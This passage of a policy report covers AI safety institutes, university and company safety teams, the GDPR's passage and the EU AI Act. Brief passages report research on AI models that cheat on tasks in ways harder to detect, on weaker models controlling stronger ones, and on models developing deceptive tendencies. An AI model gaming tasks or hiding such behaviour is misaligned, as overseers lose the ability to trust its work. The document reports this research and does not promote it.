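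A statute would protect the centre's existence better than its independence. A president could no longer close it by executive decision, and experts might be more willing to work there. But unless the law also protected the director from dismissal and required the centre to publish its findings, a future White House could repeat everything it did in 2026.

The vote shows that members of both parties will support an institute that imposes nothing on companies, but they might not support giving this one more power. A separate bill introduced in November would require testing before release but assign the reviews to the National Security Agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law before a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in January 2027.

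### Institutes elsewhere

Japan opened an institute in February 2024. That May, at a summit in Seoul, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network. Several of the newer members built their institutes from existing organisations. Singapore, for example, renamed its Digital Trust Centre, founded in 2022. Australia waited until November 2025 to provide funding for an institute, A$29.9 million over four years.

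| | Founding act | Budget | Staff | Powers | Changes of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Prime minister's announcement, October 2023 | About £66 million a year before the October 2026 increase | More than three times the US centre's | Tests models by agreement | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute from 2025 |
| **United States** | Commerce Department decision, November 2023 | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan | Less than a third of Britain's | Tests models by agreement | AI Safety Institute; CAISI from 2025; CAISSI from 2026 |
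| **Japan** | Government decision, February 2024 | – | About 23 | No power over developers | None |
| **Canada** | Government announcement, April 2024; opened that November | C$50 million over five years | – | No power over developers | None |
| **India** | Minister's announcement, January 2025 | Possibly ₹200 million to start | Draws on universities and other partners | No power over developers | None |
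| **International network** | Agreement at the Seoul summit, May 2024 | – | Members' own staff; Britain coordinates | Joint tests and shared methods | Dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025 |

India shows how a government can avoid opposition when designing an institute. In October 2024, officials consulted Meta, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, universities and civil society groups, and decided that the institute should work on standards and identifying risks rather than regulation. The EU AI Office is the network's main exception to this non-regulatory role, because it enforces a law and its investigations can lead to fines.

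In July 2025, network members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. That December, they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name may help keep the United States involved, because it describes technical work that a government can support whatever it thinks of AI safety as a cause.

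### Easy to create, easy to redirect

In December 2024, when the British and American institutes were about a year old, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued that safety advocates should start by building institutes. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), he wrote that advocates had spent too much effort on binding rules for dangers that had not yet appeared. Such rules impose burdens at once and bring benefits later, so they create organised opponents and few supporters. Institutes had met much less resistance, he wrote, and when they did become controversial, it was usually because a government had attached them to a more contentious policy.

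The features that made institutes easy to create also make them vulnerable. A minister who can open an institute alone can also redirect it without anyone else's agreement, and an institute with a small budget has few defenders. CAISI has had to rely partly on a loan. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but a company can also withhold a model, either by its own choice or at the White House's request.

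Leicht warned that Biden's executive order was in danger, and with it the institute's power and reach. Trump did repeal the order, but the institute kept its core work. The most serious damage came later, when the White House removed Burns. CAISI had no regulations to enforce, but its dealings with companies still drew it into politics, because the administration had quarrelled with one of them.

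Closeness to the head of government can help or harm an institute. In Britain, Burnham brought the institute into his own office, and his government then increased its funding. Some people hope that CAISSI's ties to the White House will bring it more prominence and money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. The halt in publication makes their worry more credible, although the halt began before the new reporting arrangement.

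Leicht also predicted that an established institute's advice would carry weight once the risks became more concrete. In late November 2026, the British institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control the technology, and that there was no reliable evidence that existing methods could control much more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. Burnham had treated AI as a minor issue when he took office in July, but he now took personal charge of it. His change also followed a cyberattack, possibly carried out with AI tools, that disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions' systems and payments. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credits the attack and the letter together. Even so, after three years of work, Britain had a team that could brief the prime minister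 when he was ready to listen.

New York started its own testing programme quickly in November 2026, but with limited access to AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul assigned the work to a research centre at Binghamton University, with computing power from an existing state partnership. The researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports, so they cannot examine a model before its release.

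### Did the new names change the work?

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the change in the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material. Observers took this to mean it would leave aside questions such as whether AI systems are biased.

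The institute's publications since then suggest a smaller change. It has continued to test whether AI models can help people with weapons and cyberattacks, which the old name also covered. It has also published research that few people would call security work. One study found that training language models to be politically persuasive made them up to 51% more persuasive but less accurate. Another found that nearly one in ten people in Britain used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. More recently, the institute has studied models that cheat by breaking the rules of a task, and found signs that the cheating becomes harder to detect as models improve.

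The American institute also kept testing unreleased models after it was renamed CAISI. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, examining their abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and that developers often provided models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it could assess their capabilities.

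CAISI's choice of other work changed more. In 2025, it published an evaluation that compared DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's AI, with leading American models and considered DeepSeek's possible effects on national security. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help federal agencies assess the AI tools they use. Both projects suit an administration that wants to compete with China and adopt AI faster. A centre devoted to safety could have done either, but might not have made them priorities.

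The language of security has probably helped both institutes keep political support. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security lets officials more easily justify secret decisions, and that they may neglect privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

Publication stopped a year after the American institute was first renamed and four months before it was renamed again, so neither change of name explains it. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that testing was continuing. Without published results, however, outsiders cannot check how thorough the testing is or whether the White House has influenced the findings.

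## Does it matter whether a university, a company or a government hosts an institute?

The host matters because it largely determines what an institute can study, what it can publish and how long it lasts. A university usually leaves researchers free to publish, but it has no unreleased frontier models for them to study. A company has the models and the computing power, but its executives can withdraw both. A government has to ask developers for access, and an election can change what it wants from the institute.

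The table below compares the usual arrangements. Individual institutes can depart from them, for example if a company agrees to give university researchers early access to a model.

| | University | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must approve it** | A faculty or department, and usually an outside funder | Senior executives | A minister or department, or a legislature if the institute needs a law |
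| **Who pays** | Donors and research funders | The company | Taxpayers |
| **Access to unreleased models** | Only if a developer offers it | Direct, but executives ration computing power | By agreement with developers |
| **Freedom to publish unwelcome findings** | Usually high | The company decides | Political leaders can stop publication |
| **Who can close it** | The university, or funders who stop paying | Senior executives | A minister, or the legislature if the institute has a statutory basis |

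### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was one of the first university groups to study existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* traces it to a gift of more than £70 million from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, then the largest in Oxford's history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made his case to the university's development office, and in 2005 a small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years, though the institute lasted nineteen years.

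Until 2016, about 60% of FHI's money came from the Oxford school that Martin had funded, 20% from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Amlin paid for research into whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, considers the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI.

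FHI found it easier to raise money after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff grew to about 40. But FHI could hire only through Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty had few administrators to handle recruitment, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. According to Sandberg, FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million.

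Even small sums were hard to use. FHI's staff counted 308 emails about one small grant, all sent after the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, a philanthropic funder offered to pay to expand FHI's Covid-19 forecasts. The university could not easily accept the grant, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, so the researchers had to give up the plan.

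Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to throttle the institute. The university thought the institute ignored its rules. In one case, FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also accepts that FHI neglected university politics.

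FHI was also a poor fit for its faculty in more basic ways. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI had also outgrown its host, and most of its staff were not philosophers. A faculty has little reason to put up with the paperwork if it gains little from an institute's success.

In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. He apologised, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August, the university concluded that he did not hold racist views. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues, and the university reportedly would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else. Senior staff considered moving to the physics department, joining a college or leaving Oxford, but many were reluctant to give up the Oxford name.

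The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university had blamed a lack of administrative capacity and denied that the email played any part.

FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, had already left. It studied how governments and companies should manage AI, and became an independent organisation in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Jade Leung was a member of the programme in 2017 and is now the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Some of what an institute's funders paid for survives its closure, because the people it trained can take their knowledge elsewhere.

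### University institutes in Berkeley and Canberra

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, also began with private money, but it fit its host better. Its founder, Stuart Russell, was already a senior computer science professor there and the co-author of a leading AI textbook. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation, but a decision was months away and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy therefore made its grant without waiting for that decision.

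The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of Berkeley's main AI research laboratory. In *Progress Report* (2023), Russell lists 32 papers its students published in a year, along with four completed doctorates. Computer science departments already reward such results. CHAI was due to hold its tenth annual workshop in June 2026, with about 250 invited guests (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026).

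Open Philanthropy funded both CHAI and FHI, so the source of funding cannot explain why only CHAI survived. CHAI's closer fit with its department probably helped, but academic respectability doesn't guarantee survival. In November 2024, Ough noted that the Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as easier for academics to understand than FHI. The Global Priorities Institute closed in July 2025, despite having published many papers in peer-reviewed journals.

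A university can also reorganise an institute. The Australian National University (ANU) and a unit of Australia's national science agency founded the 3A Institute in 2017, with an initial five-year plan to develop a new applied science for managing AI. The institute became part of ANU's School of Cybernetics. ANU's *VC's staff update* later proposed renaming the school's college the College of Systems and Society and adding units for mathematics and the environment. Changes like these spare an institute from closure but can make its original purpose harder to defend, because the institute has to compete with more subjects in the same college.

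The 3A Institute's first director, Genevieve Bell, went on to lead the Australian National University (ANU) and resigned after 20 months. InnovationAus' *Genevieve Bell relents* describes deep budget cuts and scrutiny of payments she had received from the chip maker Intel while working at ANU. Academics can also have financial ties to the technology industry, so a university that wants its AI research to be independent needs rules about those ties.

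### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company named as leaders its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a researcher who had earlier worked at FHI. It also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

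In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. The team still published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious projects.

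OpenAI had worded the promise too loosely for anyone to enforce it easily. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The promise also covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total had since quadrupled, the promised 20% would have amounted to only 5% of it. OpenAI could also have argued that other teams' work counted, because it had promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

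The team also depended on Sutskever's influence. In November 2023, he and other board members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and stopped working at the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start. Bostrom's suspension as director had a similar effect at FHI, because the university would still negotiate only with him. An institute that relies on one person's standing with its host is vulnerable wherever it is based.

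Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other parts of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and they emphasized testing models under development over theories about future ones. That is a reasonable research strategy, but in adopting it OpenAI abandoned much of what it had announced in July 2023.

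OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back former employees' shares if they disparaged it in public, and anyone who refused to sign would also lose their shares. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause, that he had not known about it and that the company was changing it. But the clause could discourage criticism without being enforced, and some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares.

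### Company money without company control

A company can also pay for safety research that somebody else runs, as OpenAI does through Britain's Alignment Project. Outside experts assess the proposals, which protects the choice of grants better than it protects the programme itself. OpenAI cannot shut down a project it dislikes halfway through, the way it shut down its own team, but it can decline to pay for the next round. Payment in kind creates another form of dependence. The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to a new British biosecurity laboratory are for their own models, so the laboratory could not spend them on a university's computers or a competitor's system.

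### What is different about government

A government can give an institute's staff security clearance. They can then use classified knowledge about weapons, which most academics and company employees cannot access, to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build one. But vetting slows hiring and can exclude foreign researchers, which is a serious drawback in a field that recruits worldwide.

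Civil service pay makes hiring harder still, because frontier developers can offer much higher salaries and shares in the company. Universities partly share this problem. Even with Open Philanthropy's money, FHI had to fit its recruits into Oxford's pay scales, according to Ough.

Elections are a risk for government institutes that universities and companies mostly avoid. In Britain and the United States, elections have so far threatened the institutes' purpose and independence more than their existence.

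### Is company research compromised, or the only kind with enough access?

Superalignment gives critics of company research a good deal of evidence. The executives who allocated computing power also had products to launch, and the employees who might have objected owned shares that the company could threaten to take away. A researcher in that position might avoid a project that could delay a release, even without being told to. Outsiders would never learn about the project, so they couldn't judge the company's research from what it published.

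In 2023, while at Berkeley, Russell publicly called for a pause in giant AI experiments and briefed US senators' staff and EU negotiators on regulation. An employee of a frontier developer would have taken a much greater personal risk by doing the same. But universities can restrict their researchers in more mundane ways. Sandberg notes that FHI lost the ability to update its own website in 2022.

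Defenders of company research can point to its better access to models and computing power. A university group studying how a model develops a tendency to deceive may need versions of the model saved during training and enough computing power to retrain it under different conditions, and developers seldom have a reason to provide either. Company researchers can also get a successful method into the next model quickly. Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Ough reports that every major language model now depends on it.

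Access to unreleased frontier models matters less for some kinds of research. CHAI's researchers found a simple strategy that beat Go programs stronger than any human player, although it would not have worked against a human. The result exposed a weakness in how people build such systems, and the researchers did not need an unreleased frontier model to find it. Research on regulation, ethics or the likely course of AI development requires even less access.

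Company research is more trustworthy on methods for controlling models than on whether a particular model is safe. A developer has good reason to want its models to be easier to control, and other researchers can test its published methods on their own models. It has much less reason to publish evidence that its next model is too dangerous to release, and outsiders need access to the model to check a claim that it is safe. Companies are probably the best place for much of the work on methods, but someone else should check whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

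### An independent body with guaranteed access

A separate institute could combine access with independence by signing a contract with each developer. The contract could require the developer to provide every new frontier model a fixed number of weeks before release, including a version without its usual safeguards. Superalignment's experience suggests that the contract should state the amount of computing power in chip-hours and set a date for each instalment, since a percentage is too easy to dispute. The developer could have a short period to remove trade secrets or dangerous details from the institute's reports, but should not be able to veto the conclusions.

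The institute's funding would need similar protection. If several companies and public funders paid several years in advance, no single donor could close the institute by withdrawing. The institute would also need to hold the money and hire staff itself, or it could end up like FHI, with a large grant it could not spend. A university could still lend its name and appoint some researchers to part-time posts.

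This arrangement would be fairly easy to adopt because only the institute, its funders and the developers would have to agree. But it could also end fairly easily, since a developer could refuse to renew the contract after an embarrassing report, or the White House could interfere, as it reportedly did with the British institute's access in September 2026.

A law that required developers to grant access would last longer, but it would face the same opposition as other binding regulation. A government could avoid some of that opposition by making access a condition of its AI contracts, since departments can often set their purchasing terms without a new law. Developers that did not want the government's business could still refuse.

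## How did the GDPR pass, and what makes it a model for AI rules?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) passed even though some of the world's richest companies lobbied to weaken it. The EU already had a data protection law to build on, and many firms preferred one European rulebook to 28 national ones. In 2013, a surveillance scandal also made it embarrassing for politicians to side with American technology companies. People who call for a "GDPR for AI" mostly want to copy the law's worldwide reach and large fines, but they could also learn from the concessions its supporters had to make.

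### From proposal to law

EU countries had followed a common Data Protection Directive since 1995, but a directive leaves each country to write its own law, and the results differed widely. In 2009, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, began consulting on a replacement. Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, counted 455 submissions to this consultation and a second consultation in 2011. Most came from private interests, and the largest group was trade associations and business networks. The Commission's justice department nevertheless wrote a draft closer to what privacy groups had asked for, and the Commission published it in January 2012.

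The draft then needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. No single government could block it, because the Council decides on such laws by qualified majority.

Lobbying intensified once the draft reached the Parliament. Rossi (2018) reports in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* that a former member of the European Parliament led Facebook's lobbying team, and that one law firm had almost half its lawyers working on the regulation. The US ambassador to the EU warned that the law would slow transatlantic trade. In *David and Goliath*, Ruohonen (2019) later used the EU's register of lobbyists to compare business and civil society groups. The average business group had only slightly more money and staff, but business groups had far more in total.

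By May 2013, members of the Parliament's lead committee had proposed more than 3,000 amendments, and the total across all committees was over 5,000. LobbyPlag, a project run by privacy activists, rated about 3,100 of them. It judged that 1,263 would weaken privacy protection, 943 would strengthen it and the rest were neutral. Some members copied wording from papers by Amazon, eBay or the American Chamber of Commerce, while several Green and Pirate members copied from digital rights groups. But according to Hildén, few long passages from the leaked lobbying papers survived in the text the Parliament approved.

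The committee approved its version in October 2013 with one vote against, and the full Parliament approved it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. The member states took until June 2015 to agree on their own position. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Parliament gave its final approval in April 2016. The law has applied since 25 May 2018, after a two-year period for organisations to prepare.

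### Did Edward Snowden save it?

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. They described how the agency obtained data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other companies. Rossi argues that the leaks rescued the GDPR. He draws on political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics", which holds that business has the most influence over issues few voters follow. To measure public attention, Rossi counted articles about internet privacy in leading newspapers from the five largest EU countries between January 2012 and March 2014. By this indirect measure, the leaks tripled the issue's salience, or how much it matters to voters.

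The mood in the Parliament changed too. In late May 2013, Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member steering the law through the Parliament, feared that he and his colleagues might only "water down existing law". That autumn, his committee agreed in just two hours to amendments that made the draft stricter. Conservative members, whose group had turned against the draft under pressure from lobbyists, called for a clause against NSA surveillance.

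Albrecht later gave a different account. In the Heinrich Boell Foundation's *If I trust you, I'll give you my data* (2016), he said that the Parliament had already made good progress before the leaks. He thought the leaks mattered because national governments could no longer claim that nobody cared about data protection.

Hildén's comparison of the drafts mostly supports Rossi. The Parliament became less receptive to business lobbying after the leaks, whereas the Council's text stayed largely in line with business interests, and the final law resembled the Council's version more than the Parliament's. Albrecht may still be right that the leaks got governments to stop delaying the law. Germany had been one of the law's fiercest opponents, but its chancellor, Angela Merkel, came out in support. Even so, the Council weakened the law by removing a general requirement that consent be "explicit"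 and adding exceptions for public authorities. The Parliament did better on fines. It wanted a maximum of 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, the Council wanted 2%, and they settled on 4%.

Other researchers give Snowden's leaks only part of the credit. *Regulating the European data-driven economy* (Laurer and Seidl, 2020) argues that existing institutions had already strengthened data protection advocates inside the Commission, which explains why its draft was strict, and that the leaks then kept lawmakers from weakening it. *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* (Kalyanpur and Newman, 2019) adds that public attention hurts foreign companies in particular, because campaigners can use those companies' money and connections to discredit the whole business side.

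*Choosing lobbying sides* (Atikcan and Chalmers, 2018) explains the GDPR's passage in a way that depends much less on Snowden. It finds that a company's economic sector mattered most in determining which side it took. Finance and retail firms had reason to oppose the GDPR, but a large and varied group of firms with more lobbying power supported it. This fits Hildén's finding that business networks wanted the old rules changed because countries interpreted them inconsistently. But companies can want uniform rules and still want them to be weak, so business support better explains why the EU passed a law than why the law was strict.

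The EU would probably have passed a regulation without the Snowden leaks, but a weaker one. Supporters of AI rules sometimes hope that an accident will help them in the same way. The leaks helped so much because the Parliament had already been working on a draft for more than a year, and because the leaks damaged the same companies that were lobbying against it. An AI accident would help less if the public blamed a hacker rather than the developer.

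### What a "GDPR for AI" would copy

The table sets out the GDPR features that AI proposals most often borrow. The right-hand column suggests how each might apply to frontier models.

| | In the GDPR | In a law on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | Covers organisations anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there | Covers any developer that offers its model in the country |
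| **Duties scaled to risk** | Riskier uses of personal data bring more duties | Models above a compute threshold, or with dangerous abilities, bring more duties |
| **Impact assessments** | An organisation assesses a high-risk use before starting, and consults the regulator if it cannot reduce the risk enough | A developer assesses a model before training or release |
| **Independent authorities** | National regulators can investigate, order an organisation to stop using data, and impose fines | A regulator can inspect models and delay their release |
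| **Fines** | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The same formula, or a higher percentage |

For a large developer, the percentage matters much more than the fixed sum. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €2 billion, a hundred times the fixed €20 million. But the GDPR halves both limits for some breaches, including failure to carry out an impact assessment. An AI law should probably not copy that, because failing to assess a dangerous model could be the most serious breach.

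The idea of scaling duties to risk came partly from industry. Hildén traces it to lobby groups such as the American Chamber of Commerce, and it entered the GDPR through the Council's draft. Under the final law, for example, a company need not tell the regulator about a data breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Supporters of AI regulation now use the same principle to justify strict duties for a few developers.

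Impact assessments are harder to carry over from the GDPR to AI. A hospital that wants to share patient records can describe what it will do with them and who might be harmed if they leak, but a developer may not know what a new model can do until it has trained and tested it, and the tests can miss something. An AI law would therefore need to require repeated tests, not just one assessment at the start, and give the regulator staff who can check them.

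### Article 22 and its limits

Article 22 is the part of the GDPR that deals most directly with automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, it may apply when a bank's software rejects a loan application without human involvement.

The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the result. Hildén argues that the contract exception largely spares banks and insurers, which are among the heaviest users of automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has since read the article more broadly. In a 2023 case about the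 German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Even on a broad reading, Article 22 has little to do with the risks of frontier models. A model that helps someone design a biological weapon has not made a decision about the future victims, and a right to human review would not help a company whose network an AI agent has broken into. Article 22 protects individuals from unfair treatment by an organisation they can identify, usually after the decision has been made. The most serious frontier risks affect many people at once, and a regulator would have to act before the harm occurred.

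Other parts of the GDPR affect frontier developers more, because the text they train models on contains personal data. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month. It restored the service after giving users more information and control over their data and adding an age check. A data protection authority can therefore interrupt a major AI product within days, but its mandate is to assess whether the developer uses personal data lawfully, not whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

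### The Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set standards for outside companies and countries without their agreement. It can work through markets, when companies follow EU rules everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost more, or through politics, when other governments copy the rules. The GDPR has had both effects to some extent. Hildén notes that many countries have adopted or planned similar laws, partly so that companies can keep transferring data from the EU.

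Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for the market effect. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate it and the will to set strict rules. The rules must also target something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to European consumers, and companies must find it costly to treat Europe separately. The last condition often fails. In April 2018, Reuters reported, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe would no longer have a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which kept them outside the GDPR.

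*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies this reasoning to the EU's AI rules. Siegmann and Anderljung expect both kinds of effect for parts of the rules, and think the market effect is especially likely for large US technology companies whose systems the EU classes as high-risk. Whether companies follow a rule outside Europe depends heavily on when in development it applies. If the EU regulated how developers train frontier models, a developer would probably follow the rule worldwide, because training a second model for Europe would be extremely expensive. If the EU required a chatbot to show users a notice, the developer could easily show it only in Europe.

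A developer can also release a model in Europe late or not at all. Strict rules are therefore most likely to spread if complying costs less than losing European customers, which may not be true for a small developer with few customers there.

### Costs, benefits and enforcement

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, the economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. From a model of the market with and without the law, they concluded that it reduces both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. The exit figures come largely from comparing the store before and after the GDPR, so other changes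 at the time could explain part of the fall.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms. EU firms reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the US firms. It estimates that, for the average firm, the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

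Whether these numbers show a failure depends on the law's purpose. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, so some of the fall in storage was intended. Likewise, an app may be no great loss if it left the market because its developer could not explain why it tracked users. Janssen and colleagues describe lost innovation as a cost whatever the privacy benefits, and do not put a value on those benefits. Garrett Johnson reviews the literature in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022) and finds that most studies document harm to firms, while consumer welfare is much harder to measure. He also reports some evidence of improved privacy.

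The same imbalance would probably affect a law on frontier models. A developer can calculate the cost of delaying a release, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safety test prevented. A government that judged the law only by what economists could measure would therefore underestimate its benefits.

Enforcement started slowly. In one of the first large penalties, France fined Google €50 million, which commentators equated to about four hours of the company's revenue, according to Hildén. Later fines were much larger. The law firm DLA Piper counted €5.88 billion in fines since May 2018 in its *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (January 2025). About a fifth of that total came from a single €1.2 billion fine, which Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

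Ireland accounted for €3.5 billion of the fines in that survey because a company deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main EU base, and many American technology companies chose Ireland. This arrangement is convenient for companies, but it makes protection across the EU depend on the regulator of one country, which has an economic reason to keep those companies happy. Lawmakers who want a strong AI regulator might do better to make one central body responsible for the largest developers.

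### Reopening the GDPR

The lobbying continued after the GDPR took effect. Ruohonen describes how consultants, law firms and industry groups exaggerated its complexity, while companies campaigned against a proposed companion law on the privacy of electronic communications. That proposal stalled, and the Commission announced its withdrawal in 2025.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the digital omnibus. *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025) describes several that would help AI developers. Developers could use personal data for AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", which is easier than obtaining each person's consent. An exemption would make it easier to use sensitive data, such as health records, in AI systems. Research with a commercial purpose could count as scientific research, for which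 the GDPR has looser rules. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data to exclude information whose holder has no reasonable means of identifying the person. MacCarthy and Propp consider that change modest because it follows a recent ruling by the Court of Justice.

The privacy campaigner Max Schrems called the proposals "the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years". In January 2026, The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* reported that two campaign groups had analysed eight major changes in the package and found that seven closely matched the positions of large technology companies. The match is good evidence of what the companies wanted, but weaker evidence that they caused the proposals. MacCarthy and Propp attribute the package mainly to Europe's own fear of falling behind in AI, and point out that the Commission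 left unchanged the two digital laws the Trump administration was most likely to target. They also doubt that looser rules will help European firms much, because fragmented markets and too little investment hold them back more.

The Commission cannot change the GDPR on its own. When MacCarthy and Propp wrote in December 2025, the Parliament and the member states still had to consider the proposal, and decisive action seemed likely during 2026. The changes to the AI Act were in a separate bill, which entered into force in July 2026. The GDPR's supporters can still try to stop the GDPR proposal in the Parliament or the Council. But they no longer have the advantage of surprise that Snowden gave them in 2013, and the Commission, which wrote the strict draft in 2012, now wants to loosen the rules.

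## What happened when the EU applied the GDPR model to AI?

In 2024, the EU passed the AI Act, a broad law that includes binding duties for developers of frontier models. France, Germany and Italy had tried to make those duties voluntary and failed. But in July 2026, the EU postponed the law's rules on sensitive uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, by sixteen months. The change took effect six days before the original deadline. That August, the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers. By early December it had fined nobody, though it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

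### Half data protection law, half product safety law

The AI Act resembles the GDPR in its scope, fines and impact assessments. It applies to any company that sells an AI system or model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and sets maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover. The highest fine, for banned practices, is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 4% under the GDPR. The Act also requires some organisations, such as public bodies and banks that score borrowers, to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's rights before they use it.

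Most of the rest comes from EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer checks its product against the law's general safety requirements before selling it, and an outside body must also check some products. Private standards organisations write technical standards that turn the requirements into detailed tests. If a product meets the standards, the authorities presume it complies with the law. The manufacturer attaches the CE mark, and national authorities can order unsafe products off the market.

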